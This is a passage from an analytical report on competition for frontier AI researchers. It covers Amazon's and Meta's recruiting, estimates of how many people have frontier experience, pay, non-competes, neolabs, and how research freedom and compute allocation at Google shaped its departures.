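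Pay and location change the basic value of the offer, the 6 in the example. Amazon could decide to pay AI researchers outside its normal scale or let them live where they liked, though other staff might then demand the same. Its reputation for being behind affects whether recruits expect other good people to join. Amazon cannot change that expectation by decision, because recruits who doubt that good colleagues will come have no reason to change their minds until some good people join.

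Amazon had already hired Luan and other Adept staff when its recruiters wrote the document. Those hires had evidently not persuaded enough other researchers to join. The Adept group may have been too small, or other researchers may not have considered it famous enough. Either way, the case counts against the idea that hiring a few well-known researchers always attracts many more.

*Amazon loses an AWS generative AI boss* (2025), a Reuters report carried by CP24 in June, described Amazon as still trying to improve its standing in AI. Amazon had introduced its own Nova models in December 2024, but it had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic and was using Anthropic's Claude in Alexa. A researcher who wanted to train Amazon's best model could reasonably wonder whether Amazon would use it.

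Location was still a concern in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock In Focus*, drawing on Business Insider, reported that Amazon was contacting former employees about AI jobs, including people it had laid off. One recruiter asked a former employee whether the office attendance rule had contributed to their departure. Business Insider had earlier reported that candidates sometimes chose rivals because Amazon required them to work in the office five days a week and near certain hubs.

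Amazon replied that it routinely rehires former staff and that the attendance rules had not changed, according to Mint's *Amazon to rehire laid-off workers for AI roles* (2026). Former employees are sensible to approach because they already know the company and many of its people, but some of them left because of conditions that Amazon is keeping.

The internal document is limited evidence. Recruiters who miss their targets have a reason to blame pay and office rules, and the public has seen only what Business Insider chose to report. A survey of candidates who turned Amazon down would be much better evidence, but none appears to be public.

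### Researchers who refused Meta

Meta's recruiting attempts suggest that high pay alone is not enough to assemble a team. In July 2025 Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines, then a start-up of about 50, with offers mostly of $200 million to $500 million over four years, and that none had accepted. Meta said it had approached only a handful of people and disputed the details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that many of his staff had also turned Meta down and that he would not raise individuals' pay to match its offers.

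The waiting game may explain some refusals, since the offers came when Meta's laboratory was only weeks old and its Llama 4 models had disappointed many users, but it cannot explain them all. In the example, joining is worth at most 15.9, or 18.9 after the pay rise, so a researcher who values their present job at 20 will refuse no matter who else accepts. A founder with a large share of a growing start-up could easily be in that position, as could someone who distrusts Meta's leaders or thinks their own employer is safer.

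If people refused Meta's offers because they were waiting for others to join first, some should accept once the team exists. If they objected to Meta itself, having more colleagues there should make no difference.

Tulloch is the best-known example of a candidate who changed his mind. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that he had refused a package that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta called that description inaccurate. He accepted an offer in October, after Meta had hired more than 50 people. This fits the waiting game, but Meta may also have improved its terms, or his view of Thinking Machines may have changed. Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder, joined Meta only in August 2026, after the laboratory had released its first model. It is not known whether Meta had tried to hire him before.

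## The supply of people who can build frontier models

Researchers can turn down enormous offers from Meta partly because other employers want them just as much. How hard firms must compete for them depends on how many people can do frontier work, how easily they move between firms, and what it costs to hire them. Any one of these can stop a firm from starting a frontier programme, even when the other two are not a problem.

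Suppose a firm needs 30 frontier-experienced people this year and has $600 million to spend on them. These figures are invented:

| People with the experience | Able and willing to move this year | Price of each | What stops the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | $5m | Number |
| 2,000 | 10 | $5m | Mobility |
| 2,000 | 200 | $30m | Price, since 30 people would cost $900m |

A bigger budget helps a firm only when price is the problem. If too few people have the experience, the firm must train its own staff, which takes years. If the people exist but cannot move, it may have to open an office where they live or wait for their contracts to run out.

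### How many people there are

Published estimates range from a few dozen people to hundreds of thousands. In a May 2025 Reuters report carried by Gulf Times, eight people estimated the size of the elite group whose work can decide whether a model succeeds or fails, and their answers ranged from a few dozen to around a thousand. Efrati guessed in *The Talent Battle Behind Musk's Feud With OpenAI* that everyone with expertise in developing large, cutting-edge models would barely fit on the bleachers of a high-school gym.

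Sam Altman gave a far higher number. He told CNBC that OpenAI could probably find many thousands of suitable people, and that tens or hundreds of thousands worldwide were capable of the work (Fortune, 2025). He had a reason to give a high estimate, since Meta was recruiting his best-known staff at the time.

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes 50,000 AI researchers, a rough estimate scaled up from about 20,000 people who wrote machine-learning papers in 2019.

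| Estimate | Who it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen to about 1,000 | Researchers who can make or break a model | Eight unnamed sources (Gulf Times) |
| 20,900 | Research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies | Public information from August 2026 (Nolan) |
| About 50,000 | AI researchers of all kinds | Paper authors, scaled up (*GATE*) |
| Tens or hundreds of thousands | People capable of the work, whether or not they have done it | Altman's guess (Fortune) |

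The estimates differ mostly because they count different people. DeepSeek's author lists suggest that a few dozen people carry most of a team's knowledge from one model to the next. If 15 developers each had a core of 30 such people, there would be 450 in total, within the range Reuters reported. If each developer had 200 people who had contributed directly to a leading model, this broader group would total 3,000. Both totals are rough and leave out people who have since changed jobs and the much larger teams at Google.

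The figure of 3,000 experienced people is the most useful one for a firm that wants to start a programme. Such a firm needs perhaps 30 of them, or 1%, and can fill its other posts with good engineers who have never trained a frontier model. A global shortage of experienced people is therefore unlikely to stop any single firm, although ten firms starting in the same year would have more trouble.

### Where they work and how often they move

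The broadest study of hiring covers AI workers in general. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, using a database of about 535 million employment records. It classes a job as AI work if its title or description contains certain keywords.

Between 2010 and 2022, the top tenth of firms increased their share of AI hires from 55.8% to 73.0%. But the leading firms kept changing. In an average year, about 27% of the most central American firms in the AI network dropped out of that group, compared with fewer than 10% in the network for other workers.

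Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple led the American ranking in 2022. Walmart was also in the top ten, which shows how broadly Li and colleagues defined AI workers. A firm can attract many AI workers and still not have a frontier programme, as Apple had none four years later.

Zeki's figures are closer to the group that matters, because they leave out managers, interns and customer-facing staff. Nolan reports how many people each laboratory hires for every one who leaves. These ratios are easy to misread because a fast-growing firm hires many people however well it keeps them. If a firm hires r people for each leaver and its staff grows by a fraction g in a year, then

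share of staff leaving = g ÷ (r − 1)

| | Hires per leaver | Average yearly growth | Implied share leaving in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 27% |

Anthropic's hiring ratio is 11 times DeepMind's, but its implied rate of departures is only about a quarter of DeepMind's. Growth accounts for the rest of the gap. The last column is approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years, and DeepMind's true figure is lower if its growth has slowed.

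DeepMind's position has still weakened a lot. Its ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracked across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki relies on public information, so it may miss some people.

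Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, disputed the idea of a talent drain in June 2026. He said the company had the biggest and broadest group of researchers of any laboratory and won its fair share of the best, according to Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*. Both accounts can be right, because DeepMind was still gaining more people than it lost.

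An older set of figures still circulates. SignalFire (2025), in *The SignalFire State of Tech Talent Report*, used LinkedIn profiles to find how many employees were still with a company two years after joining:

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta, all staff | 64% | 20% |

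SignalFire, a venture capital firm, also found that eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, and that nearly 11 moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* dates the hires in the retention table to between 2021 and early 2023, so most joined before the present competition began. The Meta figure covers the whole company because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page. In June 2026 The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* repeated the 11-to-1 figure, by then more than a year old, alongside news of fresh departures.

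### What they cost

Top researchers earn far more than other highly paid engineers. The Reuters report in Gulf Times put average pay for top engineers at large technology companies at $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in shares. Its unnamed sources said that leading OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that DeepMind had offered some people $20 million, about 37 times the engineers' average total pay. OpenAI also offered a few researchers $2 million in cash and at least $20 million in extra shares to stay, in some cases for only one more year.

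Pay is much lower in China, at least on average. In a note for investors, Dolphin Research estimated from company filings that MiniMax, a Chinese developer with fewer than 400 employees, spends about 160,000 yuan a month on each member of its research staff. That is roughly $270,000 a year at seven yuan to the dollar.

Large compute budgets help explain the highest offers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Leading AI companies* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a researcher who made the compute 1% more productive would be worth nearly $400 million a year. Few people could be sure of doing so, but a firm does not need to be very confident to offer $20 million.

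*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that research staff, including their share awards, accounted for 29% to 49% of the full cost of developing each of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. As *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) explains, Cottier and colleagues multiplied public salary data by the number of contributors named in each model's technical report, and contributor lists are an unreliable guide to team size.

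Company accounts have since replaced that method. MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Epoch AI combined these with press reports about Anthropic:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |
| Compute for research and development | $4.1bn | $142m | $183m |
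| Staff | At most $2.9bn | $48m | $72m |
| Staff as a share of all spending | At most 30% | 15% | 23% |
| Staff as a share of staff plus development compute | At most 41% | 25% | 28% |

Anthropic's staff figure is an upper limit because it is what remains after subtracting compute, so it probably includes rent, marketing and other costs. The bottom row is the closest match to the earlier estimates, though it includes sales and office staff. By that measure, the two Chinese companies were slightly below Cottier's range in 2025.

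Staff costs are probably falling relative to compute costs. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, while Zeki's figures imply that its research and engineering staff grew about two and a half times a year. Average pay would have to rise by about 60% a year for staff costs to keep up. A firm that can afford the chips can therefore afford the people, so the cost of staff rarely stops a well-resourced firm from starting a frontier programme.

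### What changes the supply

New researchers mostly come from doctoral programmes, which respond slowly to demand because a doctorate takes about five years. People finishing in 2026 chose their field before ChatGPT existed. Stanford's AI Index found that about 71% of new AI doctoral graduates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from about 41% in 2011. Companies also recruit the university staff who would teach the next group of researchers. Bratton's *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* describes one investor's effort to persuade academics not to leave.

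Firms can recruit from other fields more quickly. Zeki told Reuters that Anthropic had hired theoretical physicists. Sébastien Bubeck, who moved from Microsoft to OpenAI in 2024, said his team included mathematicians who would not otherwise have entered AI.

Such people still lack the knowledge that comes from training large models. Papers describe the designs that worked, but a team also learns from failed experiments and from faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the hidden work, including small-scale experiments, making synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. Only members of well-equipped teams can do this work, so the number of people with frontier experience grows mainly with the number of serious programmes.

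SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that 12 large technology companies were hiring about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, but only 11% fewer engineers overall. These figures cover all kinds of software jobs, so they may not describe research posts. But a firm that wants to hire young staff, as DeepSeek did, should face less competition for graduates than for experienced people.

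#### Employment contracts

A non-compete clause stops an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California law makes nearly all such clauses void, and since 2024 it has also applied this rule to contracts signed outside the state. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can resign on Friday and start at Meta on Monday, although neither the researcher nor Meta may take OpenAI's trade secrets.

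British courts enforce non-competes that go no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's business. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some DeepMind staff in Britain had clauses lasting up to a year, during which they were paid not to work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects clauses of six to 12 months to slow hiring by new laboratories. In China an employer can impose a non-compete of up to two years on senior staff and people who know its secrets, provided it compensates them during that time.

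A year is a long wait in this field because a model a year behind the leaders is barely near the frontier. After a year, a researcher still has their judgement and general skill, but much of their specific knowledge is out of date. A large firm can avoid the delay by opening an office in California, but a British start-up may have to wait.

The best evidence on how much non-competes reduce movement is older. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) studied inventors in Michigan, which began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident. Inventors there became about 8% less likely to change employers, and the effect was roughly twice as large for specialists. The effect on AI researchers could be larger because they are specialists, or smaller because they get unusually good offers.

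#### Borders

Visa rules affect the future supply of researchers more than the hiring of famous ones. In September 2025 the United States introduced a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, its main permit for skilled workers, for applicants living abroad. The fee equals 1% of annual pay for a researcher earning $10 million and two thirds for a graduate earning $150,000. Some leading researchers can also use visas for people of exceptional ability.

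Migration has redirected a small scientific field before. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of computer weather forecasting, describes how graduate students moved from Japan to the United States after the Second World War while Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a leading meteorologist, left for Sweden. It argues that America's lead in attracting AI researchers is now fragile too.

China has restricted some AI researchers' travel abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These limits help Chinese firms keep staff whom American firms might otherwise hire. But they may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, if those researchers fear being unable to leave again.

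### Neolabs

Large firms also compete with neolabs, new investor-funded laboratories that put research ahead of near-term products. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

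The money is unevenly spread. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion, though The Economist's total may not include all of it. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company led by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in its first round and had recruited four more DeepMind veterans by September 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*).

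Each neolab reduces the number of experienced people a large firm can hire and raises the pay that those who remain can ask for. Anyone with a realistic chance of raising $1 billion can compare a job offer with a founder's shares.

Neolabs can also add to supply by training new staff and by letting large firms hire a complete team after investors have paid for its early experiments. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all hired teams this way from an earlier group of start-ups in 2024. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* predicts that large firms may buy promising laboratories that run short of resources. That looks plausible, because the $23 billion that all 29 neolabs raised would cover only about seven months of Anthropic's compute spending at its latest rate.

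Buying a team has become more expensive. Microsoft paid about $9 million for each member of Inflection's staff in 2024, including the licence to Inflection's models. A year later, investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion when it had 50 to 60 people, or at least $200 million per person. A firm can avoid that price by recruiting individuals, as Meta did with two of Thinking Machines' founders, but then it doesn't get a team that already works together.

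Not every neolab is a good source of experienced staff. FutureSearch counts roughly 320 employees at Reflection AI but identifies only a small number as senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. A buyer would be paying mainly for people who had learned at Reflection, and their value would depend on how good its models turned out to be.

### AI that does AI research

If AI can do much of the work of building AI, a late starter may need fewer scarce experts. Most evidence that AI is already doing this work comes from the laboratories. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers would pay, had recently been doubling about once a month. The usage records can only have come from OpenAI, and usage may rise much faster than what the researchers achieve.

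Staff opinions are not much better evidence. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that they used its Claude models in about 60% of their work and that this made them 50% more productive. A month earlier, METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

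The tools in that trial are long out of date. In early 2026 METR reported signs that newer tools did save time, but many programmers would no longer accept tasks they had to do without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. The earlier trial is still a good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own productivity, including those from inside AI companies.

Hiring gives a rough independent check on whether AI is replacing researchers. At the companies with the best access to these tools, technical staff has grown by an average of 97% a year (OpenAI) and 152% a year (Anthropic), according to Zeki. So AI has not yet made researchers unnecessary there. It could still have made each one more productive, which may lead a firm to hire more of them. Job advertisements cannot settle this either. Epoch AI found that sales was the largest hiring category at both companies, but a single advertisement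 may lead to ten hires or none.

AI's effect on staffing depends on whether extra research labour is useful without extra compute. Suppose a team designs 100 experiments a week and has enough chips to run 120. If AI lets the team design 1,000, the team can still run only 120, which is 20% more than before. The gain would be larger if AI also chose better experiments or found ways to run them on fewer chips.

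Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) used data on wages, staff numbers and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to estimate how well labour can replace compute. The estimate depended on how they measured compute. They also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their findings inconclusive and proposes giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be a much better test but expensive.

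*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests an easier measure, the share of research spending that goes to compute. That share should rise as AI takes over work from people. But it also rises when a company trains larger models, as Anthropic and others have been doing, so the figure is hard to interpret by itself.

AI tools will probably reduce a new entrant's need for ordinary engineers before they reduce its need for research leads. A firm can buy coding agents, but someone must still judge whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a training run costing $100 million. The leading developers also use their newest models internally before selling them, and their terms restrict customers from using the models to build competing ones. A late starter therefore gets less help from AI tools than the leading developers do.

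### Whether talent is the constraint

Many people argue that talent must be the real constraint, since large firms have plenty of money but few have frontier models. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a 2025 essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, similarly describes talent as the new bottleneck now that compute is more abundant.

It is true that large firms have the money, and even Meta's most expensive hires cost little compared with its data centres.

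Few large firms have frontier models, but some of the others never tried to build one. Apple chose not to spend heavily, SoftBank preferred to invest in OpenAI, and a contract restricted Microsoft until late 2025. Among firms that made a sustained attempt, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all got close to the best models, and Alibaba and ByteDance probably did. Amazon is the main doubtful case. If talent were scarce enough to keep rich firms out, more of these attempts should have failed. However, firms that expected trouble hiring may not have tried, which would inflate the success rate.

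The conclusion also depends on nothing else being scarce, and compute is the strongest rival explanation. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Oracle has no frontier programme, and Microsoft and Amazon trail smaller companies that rent chips from them, so owning compute is not enough.

Firms that own chips may not have them free for research. Epoch AI doubts that the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta use even half of their parents' compute, because the rest serves cloud customers and other products. Satya Nadella testified that Microsoft had to take chips from its own AI teams to supply OpenAI. Developers that copy another developer's methods still need compute for research. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

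Compute and talent are hard to separate because each attracts the other. Noam Brown, a researcher with several offers in 2023, told Reuters that he chose OpenAI, although it was not his best offer financially, because it would put both people and compute behind his work. A firm may therefore be unable to hire researchers because it has too few chips to offer them.

Training data explains less about which large firms start frontier programmes. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* argues that data would cost more than everything else if developers paid the people who produced it. Developers mostly do not pay them, and xAI and DeepSeek both found enough data to get near the frontier within two years. Better data can help one model beat another, but there is little sign that a lack of data has kept a rich firm from starting a programme.

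Management explains more than is usually argued. Google employed the inventors of the Transformer, and in 2022–23 DeepMind made nearly half of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google also had its own chips and a vast amount of data. OpenAI still released ChatGPT first, and Google spent the following years catching up. Meta had hundreds of people with experience of training large models when Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025, and it responded by changing who was in charge as well as hiring.

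The supply of talent still limits how quickly a firm can catch up, especially if researchers doubt that they will get chips or good colleagues there. Amazon seems to have had this problem. But a shortage of talent does not explain why Apple has no programme, or why Google fell behind despite having more researchers than anyone else.

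## Researchers' freedom inside the firm

Individual researchers' freedom to choose problems, use compute, publish and object can help a firm hire the people it needs for a frontier programme, but it can also stop them from working on the same project. Google attracted many of its AI researchers by letting them work on almost anything they liked, which may have made it harder for the company to train one very large model.

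### Four kinds of freedom

Researchers may be free to choose what they study, to use compute for it without a long search for approval, and to publish the results outside the firm. They may also be free to object, which means they can criticise the firm's plans, or refuse to work on them, without losing their jobs.

A firm can let researchers choose what to work on without giving them enough compute to do it. In 2025 Andrew Dai, a researcher at Google, noticed that its Gemini model could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He was free to work on the problem, but according to Bloomberg's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), he concluded that he would never get enough compute for it there, so he left and founded a start-up, Elorian. Similarly, in 2023 OpenAI set up a team to study the control of superintelligent AI and promised it 20%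 of the compute the company had secured so far. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received close to that amount.

Google Brain, Google's main AI research group until 2023, gave its staff wide freedom to choose problems and publish. But in December 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She objected and left within days. Google said she had resigned, but she said Google had fired her.

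### What freedom is worth to recruits

Researchers may want freedom because they enjoy following their own ideas, or because published work helps them get their next job. Either way, a firm that offers this freedom should be able to hire them for lower pay.

It is hard to measure how much less pay scientists accept in return for freedom, because the best scientists may get both high pay and freedom. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, later a journal article (2004), dealt with this by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed 107 biologists with 223 offers between them, most of whom were finishing temporary research posts. After leaving out jobs outside research and people with only one offer, he had 66 biologists with 166 offers, of which 123 had enough detail for the salary analysis.

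Among job offers made to the same scientist, those that allowed publishing paid about 25% less than those that did not. The difference disappeared when Stern compared offers without accounting for who received them, which suggests that abler scientists were getting both more money and more freedom.

More than 90% of the 123 job offers allowed publishing, so the 25% figure depends on at most about a dozen that didn't. The pay gap was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern excluded academic jobs, which is the comparison closest to a choice between two companies. His evidence on freedom to choose projects suggests that it also comes with lower pay, but this evidence is no stronger. Of 53 biologists who ranked their offers, 16 ranked the best-paid one highest for this freedom. They had about 2.5 offers each, so roughly 21 would have done so by chance.

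Later work found that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering who were nearing the job market. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give it up without extra pay. Students who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at leading universities, wanted more money to stop publishing. They also wanted higher pay even when they could publish, so a firm that offers this freedom should not expect to hire the best people cheaply.

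In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier analysis of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach argue that a secretive firm can hire people who don't care about publishing, but that these people may be less able on average and the firm will struggle to recruit the very best. Apple seems to have reached a similar view in December 2016, when it began to let its AI researchers publish after years of secrecy, but it still had no frontier AGI programme ten years later.

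These studies are mostly about biologists and students, and AI researchers may have different tastes. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred universities. In AI the most important resource is compute, so a firm that restricts publishing may be able to compensate by offering researchers more of it.

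AI researchers accept less publishing when they move to companies. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) tracked 42,000 of them over two decades. Those who left universities permanently for industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, while their earnings rose 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. Companies were also paying for skills that had become much more valuable to them, so the increase was not solely compensation for publishing less.

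Publishing also helps rival firms identify researchers to hire. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied 150,000 computer science researchers and found that papers at AI conferences predicted moves to top technology firms more strongly than moves to universities. A firm that restricts publishing may therefore lose some recruits but keep its existing staff more easily.

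### What a firm pays for control

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models when an employer should direct its scientists and when it should leave them alone. The employer wants a scientist to take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p and is worth V if it does. The scientist might prefer another approach, which earns the employer nothing.

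The scientist could earn R in another profession. Once the work begins, there is a probability α that he or she will prefer the practical approach anyway. Having to follow the less attractive approach is as bad for the scientist as losing z in pay. A scientist with guaranteed freedom will work for R, but a firm that always insists on the practical approach has to pay

w = R + (1 − α) × z

because the scientist expects to work against his or her preference with probability 1 − α. The firm then expects to make pV − w. If it left the scientist free, it would expect αpV − R. Direction is the better choice when pV > z.

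Suppose R is $100,000, α is 0.5 and z is $300,000. The directed scientist costs $250,000, and these are the expected profits:

| Expected value of the practical approach (pV) | With direction | With freedom |
|---|---|---|
| $260,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $750,000 | $400,000 |

Freedom therefore suits early research, when success is worth little because many uncertain steps remain. As a project gets closer to a valuable product, the extra pay matters less and the employer gains more from having everyone work on it.

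Aghion and colleagues wrote the model mainly to compare universities with firms. A university's promise of freedom is believable because its managers have little to gain by breaking it, whereas a firm's managers may go back on theirs once the work becomes valuable. In one version of the model, managers know enough to intervene only with probability λ, and the wage becomes R + λ(1 − α)z. If λ were 0.2 in the example, the scientist's wage would be $130,000. As the project's value rises, managers make more effort to inform themselves, which reduces the scientist's freedom.

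The pay gap in the example is much larger than the one Stern found. If directed scientists cost a third more, equivalent to a 25% discount for freedom, then freedom can be both profitable and better than direction only when α is above 0.75, meaning that scientists choose the firm's preferred approach more than three quarters of the time without being told to. Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern's figure leaves out scientists who would never consider a job without freedom. They also show that freedom is worth more if the scientists' own projects sometimes lead to whole new lines of research, as Google Brain's Transformer did.

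The model leaves out compute costs, which weakens the case for freedom in frontier AI. Suppose a researcher without this freedom earns $1 million a year and uses $5 million of compute. If the researcher would accept 25% less pay in exchange for freedom, the firm would save $250,000, but it would lose all of that if the researcher then spent 5% of the compute on work the firm can't use.

### Why free choice can scatter compute

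A large training run also needs all its chips at the same time. If 20 researchers each control a twentieth of a firm's chips, a researcher who wants to use them all has to persuade the other 19 to stop their own work. Even if each colleague were 90% likely to agree, and decided independently, all 19 would agree only about 14% of the time.

Google Brain divided its chips in much this way, according to David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and then spent about a year in charge of Google's work on large language models. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he described a "Brain Credit Marketplace" in which researchers used credits to buy chips at prices that depended on demand. He said that anyone planning a giant run had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues not to work.

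Luan contrasted this with OpenAI, where managers left some room for researchers' own ideas but put most resources behind a few large bets. While his team was building GPT-3, he worried constantly that Noam Shazeer at Google, who was already talking about trillion-parameter models, would get there first. He thought Google would have won if it had given Shazeer half of its chips.

This explanation makes OpenAI look good, and Luan helped to run the company. But Dai and Anna Goldie, another former Google researcher, gave Bloomberg the same basic description of the credits. Goldie remembered the system more fondly. Colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Researchers could therefore combine compute without a manager's order, at least for medium-sized projects.

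Brain's use of credits to share compute can explain only part of Google's delay. It may be why OpenAI reached GPT-3 first, but not why OpenAI was first with a popular chatbot. OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 6,144 of Google's own chips. By then, Google was clearly able to assemble a very large training run.

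### Google's chatbots and departures

Google had a chatbot, Meena, well before ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, Shazeer and their colleagues built it, and Google published a paper on it in January 2020. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the two men had pressed Google to let outsiders use Meena, and that executives had refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 to found Character.AI. Google had let them choose the problem, train the model and publish how it worked, but executives decided whether to release it.

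All eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Transformer paper had left Google by August 2023. Seven co-founded companies, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay by a researcher Google had recently laid off, attributes much of Brain's staff losses to a belief that Google was holding back its best research instead of developing it. That fits what happened with Meena, although investors were also offering AI researchers a lot of money in 2021, and some of the eight would probably have left anyway.

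Researchers at Brain could study what they wanted, but many also wanted their work to reach the public. If this explanation is right, people were leaving because a group of researchers pursuing separate projects had little power to make that happen.

### After the merger

Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its more centrally managed London laboratory, in April 2023. Modern Descartes predicted that projects would be cancelled and that friction between the two cultures would wipe out any gain in efficiency. The second prediction looks too pessimistic, because Google released its first Gemini models that December and stayed near the frontier afterwards.

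Researchers at Google lost freedom. Dai told Bloomberg that Google paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 because of a large training run, and that some people then abandoned their work. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrinks during big runs. Dai said that people who want more now tend to pick short-term questions whose answers could go into the next Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that researchers were rewarded with compute and promotion for joining the main project and threatened with having no chips if they stayed out.

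Central control can also hold back a good idea. Ioannis Antonoglou worked on Gemini but thought Google was giving too little compute to training after pre-training. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, believed reinforcement learning would be the next big advance, and in 2024 they left to found Reflection AI. Within months, OpenAI showed how much reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning, and every leading developer now relies on it.

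Such people may care less about how much compute they have than about controlling it. Google offered Goldie more chips to stay, but she left to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, where she says she has about as much compute as Google had offered. At Ricursive, she told Bloomberg, "I don't need to ask like 10 layers above me for permission". This is the problem with promises that Aghion and colleagues model, because a firm can later take back the chips it gives a researcher.

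Bloomberg heard similar complaints from current employees, but the researchers it named had all left Google, and several were running start-ups that compete with Google for staff. Google said its process balances customers' needs with long-term research. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has said that leaders try to make sure DeepMind has what it needs for the best models. This fits the former employees' accounts, because protecting the main model leaves fewer resources for other work.

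More departures followed in 2026. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-founder of Brain, left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with three senior colleagues, as The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reported. In *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, SemiAnalysis, an opinionated newsletter for investors, said that DeepMind's reinforcement-learning teams had lost many people and that compute was poorly allocated, and it stopped counting DeepMind as a frontier laboratory. That judgment looks premature now that Google has announced Gemini 4. Lost freedom is also an unlikely reason for Dean's departure, since few people at Google can have had more freedom than he did.

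### FAIR and Yann LeCun

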